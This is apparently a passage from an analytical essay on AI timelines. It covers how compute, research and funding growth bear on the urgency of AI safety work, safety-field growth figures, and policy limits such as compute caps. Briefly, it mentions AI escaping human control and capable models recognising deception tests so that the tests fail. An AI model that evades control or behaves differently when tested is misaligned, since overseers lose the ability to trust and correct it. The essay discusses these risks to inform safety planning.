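| Kokotajlo's programming speed-up, automated coder | the gain doubles every 10 months instead of 5 | from May 2028 to early 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's first model, automated coder | how much easier each doubling of the horizon becomes | anywhere from 2028 to 2050 |

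The effect of slower growth depends mainly on how much progress remains when the slowdown begins. If compute growth slows at the end of 2028, an automated coder that would have arrived in spring 2028 isn't delayed. If a milestone is still ten doublings of the time horizon away, slowing from one doubling every 7 months to one every 23 months delays it by more than 13 years.

For that reason, forecasters with different timelines need different data. A forecast that AI will take over research in 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up research today, and hardly at all on the supply of chips in 2029. A forecast of AGI in the 2040s depends more on how fast compute grows and algorithms improve after 2030 than on what happens to them before then.

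## Whether growth in inputs is a reason to act sooner on safety

Many people argue that fast-growing inputs make AI safety urgent, where safety means research and policy to reduce the harm AI could do. The argument has four premises:

1. Compute and research effort are growing so fast that AGI has a real chance of arriving within a few years.
2. Unsafe AGI could do enormous harm that nobody could undo.
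3. Some safety work takes years, and extra money or people can't shorten it much.
4. Nobody will know the date far enough ahead to start that work in time.

If all four premises are true, people should start the slow work on safety now. Growth in inputs supports only the first premise. 80,000 Hours considers it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10 percent. It supports the second premise with separate evidence about new weapons of mass destruction, a small minority seizing political and economic power, and AI systems escaping human control. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control can therefore accept the measurements of compute and still reject the conclusion.

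A simple inequality shows how much growth data can contribute. A safety measure is worth its cost *c* if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI arrives early, *r* is how much the measure would then reduce the probability of disaster, and *L* is the size of the loss. With invented figures of 10 percent for *p*, one percentage point for *r* and $10 trillion for *L*, the measure is worth up to $10 billion. If new data on compute raised *p* to 20 percent, the measure would be worth up to $20 billion. But people who agree about compute could easily disagree about *r* by a factor of 100.

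### Preparing for the earliest plausible date

Turchin argues that safety work should aim to be ready by the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, not the median. He compares this to predicting a bridge's collapse, where people need to know the earliest time it might fall rather than the average. If researchers plan to finish by the median date, there is a 50 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives before they are ready.

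Turchin set the threshold at a 5 percent cumulative chance in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, an earlier version of the paper. The 2021 version keeps that threshold in the text but uses 10 percent in the abstract. In the survey of AI researchers that he used, the chance of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, so counting from 2018, it would reach 5 percent in 2022 and 10 percent in 2026.

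The comparison with a bridge also has a weakness. Any bridge has some chance of collapsing tomorrow, so engineers choose an acceptable risk and weigh it against the cost of a stronger bridge. Turchin partly agrees. The survey's figures put the chance of AGI on any given day at about 0.003 percent, which he considers too high for a global catastrophe. But he adds that little can be done about it, and that rushed action could interfere with slower work that reduces the risk more.

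On today's forecasts, Turchin's rule leaves very little time. *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, shows Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches the top human experts. His 10 percent date was 2027, but he gave a 72 percent chance that such AI would arrive after the current US presidential term and a 24 percent chance that it would arrive after January 2037. If everyone had prepared only for 2027, nobody would have started longer projects that could help in those later years.

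Ord recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this. He worries that hedging has turned into a bet on early AI among people who already work on AI risk.

Growth in inputs matters because it affects the yearly chance of AGI, and the right amount of hedging depends on that chance. The table gives the probability that a project produces useful results before AGI arrives, assuming the yearly chance is constant.

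| Years until the project pays off | 4.4% a year | 15% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 85% | 70% |
| 3 | 87% | 61% | 34% |
| 5 | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| 10 | 64% | 20% | 3% |

The 4.4 percent column matches Ord's estimate of a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. The 15 percent column matches the average that Todd's probabilities imply through 2029. To be better than a one-year project, a ten-year project must do 1.5 times as much good at 4.4 percent, 4.3 times at 15 percent, and 25 times at 30 percent.

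Ord applies the same reasoning to books, which take about five years to have much effect. On his forecast, a new book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after taking into account the chance that AI comes early.

### Which work to do early

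If research effort multiplies by *g* every year until AGI arrives, the share of it that takes place in the last *k* years is:

share = 1 − *g*^(−*k*)

If the amount of AI research grows 25 percent a year, the last five years account for 67 percent of all the research done. At 60 percent, the figure used earlier for staff who improve the leading models, they account for 90 percent. Early safety researchers therefore have to work without most of what the field will eventually know. Safety researchers in 2016, for example, worked before the transformer existed.

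In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord described early researchers as nearsighted. They may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or spend years on something that later tools make easy. He thought specific research done then could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. At the time, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI.

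Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable early. One is working out whether a whole movement is heading in the wrong direction, since an earlier correction helps for longer. Others are building skills and political influence, which last, and recruiting people, who can bring in more recruits. He suggested that one early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Technical safety staff have grown by about 21 percent a year, a rate that would multiply their number by about seven in a decade, so a hundredfold return would require recruitment far more effective than the field's average growth suggests.

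Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work can't begin until earlier work is finished, which he calls serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is in place, however many people they hire. Similarly, if a research problem has five stages that each take a year, a huge budget in the final year can fund many attempts at the first stage but none at the fifth. Serial depth is the main support for the third premise, but it was the consideration Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

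Institution-building is better evidence that some work can't be done late. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the 2026 essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. A government can hire them at short notice only because someone started the field a decade earlier.

The faster inputs grow, the more likely it is that safety researchers who start now will end up studying obsolete systems, but also that they may not finish in time if they wait. If training compute grows 5× a year, the largest models at the end of a five-year research programme use about 3,000 times as much compute as those at the start.

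In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting people, and doing more of the direct research after that. That decade is over, and most forecast timelines are now much shorter, so the same reasoning now favours more direct research. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* separates the probability of early AI from how much good an effort would do if AI came early. It concludes that the usual case for focusing on early AI leaves out major advantages of longer timelines, and that the best focus depends on the problem and the resources someone has.

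### How fast the safety field is growing

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists safety organisations and estimates that their full-time technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in September 2025, and their non-technical staff from about 100 to about 500. An exponential curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 grows 21 percent a year. Part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff comes from new public bodies, such as the European AI Office, which has an estimated 50 people.

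The list misses many people. It includes 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Six months later, a Bloomberg column counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work. Mentat says the column did not specify its definition. The list also leaves out most academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

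The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so 373 is about 3.4 percent. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) compares investment in these roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful.

The share of staff who work on safety can fall even as their number rises. Suppose safety staff at the four companies grow 21 percent a year and total staff grow 50 percent a year, as OpenAI's total did in the year to March 2026. After three years, the number of safety staff would rise from 373 to about 660, but their share would fall from 3.4 to 1.8 percent. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published comparable counts of these teams covering several years.

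*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, found that safety articles grew 312 percent from 2018 to 2023, or about 33 percent a year, but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. ETO defines safety very broadly. Under a narrower definition, the share of accepted papers on safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. A language model sorted those papers by their titles and abstracts, so the exact figures depend on which papers it counted as safety.

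Most of the recent growth in these conference papers comes from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. These groups supported five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 in 2026. A count of staff at safety organisations therefore misses much of the growth. Some of the new papers may be only loosely relevant to the dangers of AGI, since interpretability and resistance to attacks are useful for ordinary products too.

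Funding is growing faster still. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. About two-thirds of the increase comes from two uncertain entries. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million, but the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

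| Measure | Safety, growth per year | Comparison, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 21% (technical, fitted since 2010) | 50% (all OpenAI staff, to March 2026) |
| Articles, broad definition | 33% (2018–2023) | about the same (all AI research) |
| Papers accepted at three conferences | 150% (2022–2025) | 35% (all accepted papers) |
| Money | about 230% (grants, 2026 expected) | 84% (capital expenditure at four cloud companies, third quarter of 2026) |

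Safety papers and funding are growing faster than those for the rest of AI, though from a tiny base. Expected safety grants for 2026 equal about a quarter of 1 percent of what the four cloud companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Staff figures suggest that safety is falling behind at the companies that build the leading models, but this is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence.

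The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May that aimed to attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Whether growth in safety research is enough depends on the kind of problems it has to solve. If there is a fixed set of problems, such as how to tell whether a model is lying, the total work done so far matters most. If each new generation of models brings new problems, safety research has to grow along with model development.

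More money won't quickly produce more experienced researchers. Safety organisations report a shortage of senior people who can supervise newcomers, and each senior person can mentor only a few at a time. Recruitment therefore also benefits from an early start.

Much of the funding for AI safety also depends on the success of AI companies. The news site TNW describes a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, with combined philanthropic assets of about $370 billion, could give away around $37 billion a year, though only part of that would go to AI safety. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies' value or revenue fell by 80 percent within two years. AGI would probably come later after such a crash, leaving more time for slow research but less money to pay for it. A funder that wants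 to support long projects should therefore keep some of its money out of AI shares.

### Safety research by AI systems

AI systems that do safety research weaken the claim that spending more money later can't get this work done in time. Anthropic's agents have beaten experienced researchers at fixing well-defined faults in small models. If a developer can run thousands of such agents, it can expand that kind of safety research as fast as it can get chips. The amount of compute a company gives to safety would then be a better measure of its safety effort than the size of its safety team.

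But someone first has to define the faults and build reliable tests for them, and AI is still much weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. Tests and clear problem definitions are therefore good candidates for early human work, because agents can use them as soon as they are capable enough. Agents help less with safety research that has no clear measure of success. For example, it is hard to check whether a test for deception works on a very capable model if the model can recognise the test.

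Developers can also use the same agents to make AI more powerful. If agents speed up safety and capabilities research equally, safety researchers get more done each year but have fewer years to do it in. Agents do not speed up work that depends on people, such as negotiating a treaty or training inspectors. AI labour therefore strengthens the case for starting early on institutions, but weakens the case for starting early on research that agents will soon do cheaply.

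### Objections to urgency

Growth in inputs is a weak basis for expensive policy. A strict rule imposes costs as soon as it takes effect, while input growth leads to early AGI only if several uncertain assumptions all hold. Past extrapolations have also gone badly wrong. In 2018, training compute appeared to be doubling every 3.4 months, just before the largest runs almost stopped growing.

Ord answers that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to plan for whichever date they prefer. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't assume that it won't. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about a plane that 30 percent of experts expect to explode. Both comparisons work best when precautions have few downsides. Taking another flight is a minor inconvenience, but a halt to AI development would delay medicines and other benefits for everyone. The comparisons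 therefore support research, testing and emergency plans better than they support a long pause.

Ord argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is not a neutral option. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude emergency measures will still be possible.

Haste can also produce bad rules. Turchin himself warned that quick attempts to ban AI would probably fail and would damage long-term work on safety. When he first submitted his paper, reviewers advised him to remove its dates because they might encourage governments to pursue AI themselves. If governments did so, the inputs could grow faster.

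People who name an early date also risk losing credibility if that date passes without incident. Ord expects some of that loss in 2027, because many news outlets presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If AGI then arrives in 2035, the people who prepared for it may have less influence than if they had given a range.

The case for safety work also does not depend on short timelines. Even Erdil, who argues for multidecade timelines, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 would be in mid-career by then. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says safety incidents already affect millions of users, which is a reason to act even if AGI never arrives. Growth in inputs should therefore affect whether people choose quick or slow projects much more than whether they do safety work at all.

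### Limits on compute and research

Some proposals would slow the growth in inputs. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, wants certification for data centres, speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, according to Manifund. Limits on compute are the easiest to enforce because chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity, while people can share a better algorithm by email.

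A cap on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. At the rates 80,000 Hours estimates, effective compute grows 12× a year. With training compute fixed, better algorithms would still raise it 3× a year, so the same increase in effective compute would take about 2.3 times as long (ln 12 / ln 3). Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly under a cap.

To stop effective compute from growing, regulators would have to lower a cap on training compute by two-thirds every year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would fall to 2 × 10²⁴ in five years, about seven times what GPT-3 used. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, a training run at the cap would cost about 1,800 times less than at the start. Regulators would then have to watch far more companies, including many that could hide a run among ordinary computing.

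A different weakness of a temporary pause in large training runs is that developers could jump to much bigger models as soon as it ended, if companies kept buying chips in the meantime. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× a year, it would be 6.8× as large after two years. OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 may have come from a similar backlog of unused research and compute. Limits on chip production would prevent such a jump, but they would also raise costs for everyone who uses AI.

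A delay reduces risk only if people use the extra time. If technical safety work kept growing 21 percent a year, a two-year delay would raise the total amount by about 46 percent. The extra work could help a great deal if researchers are close to a solution, but very little if they are working on the wrong problem.

The effect of a restriction can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. US export controls on advanced chips slow China's access to compute in the short run, but Ord points out that they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that industry may not matter much. If it arrives in 2035, China would have had 13 years to build the industry, and the controls might have helped China get ahead.

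In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason objects that the ban would cover existing systems. A broad definition of precursors gives developers more warning before superintelligence, but makes the ban more burdensome and harder to pass.

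A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. 80,000 Hours thinks a severe regulatory crackdown could delay progress considerably but probably wouldn't prevent it forever, because AI's military and economic advantages are so large. An international agreement could last longer but would take years to negotiate, so governments that might want one in 2030 have a reason to start talks before they know whether they will need it.

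In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would restrict research labour instead of compute, and would target the feedback loop that the shortest timelines depend on. It would also be much harder to check, because an inspector can estimate the number of chips in a building from its power supply, but would need a company's internal records to find out how much of its research AI was doing. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised safety inspections between leading AI companies.
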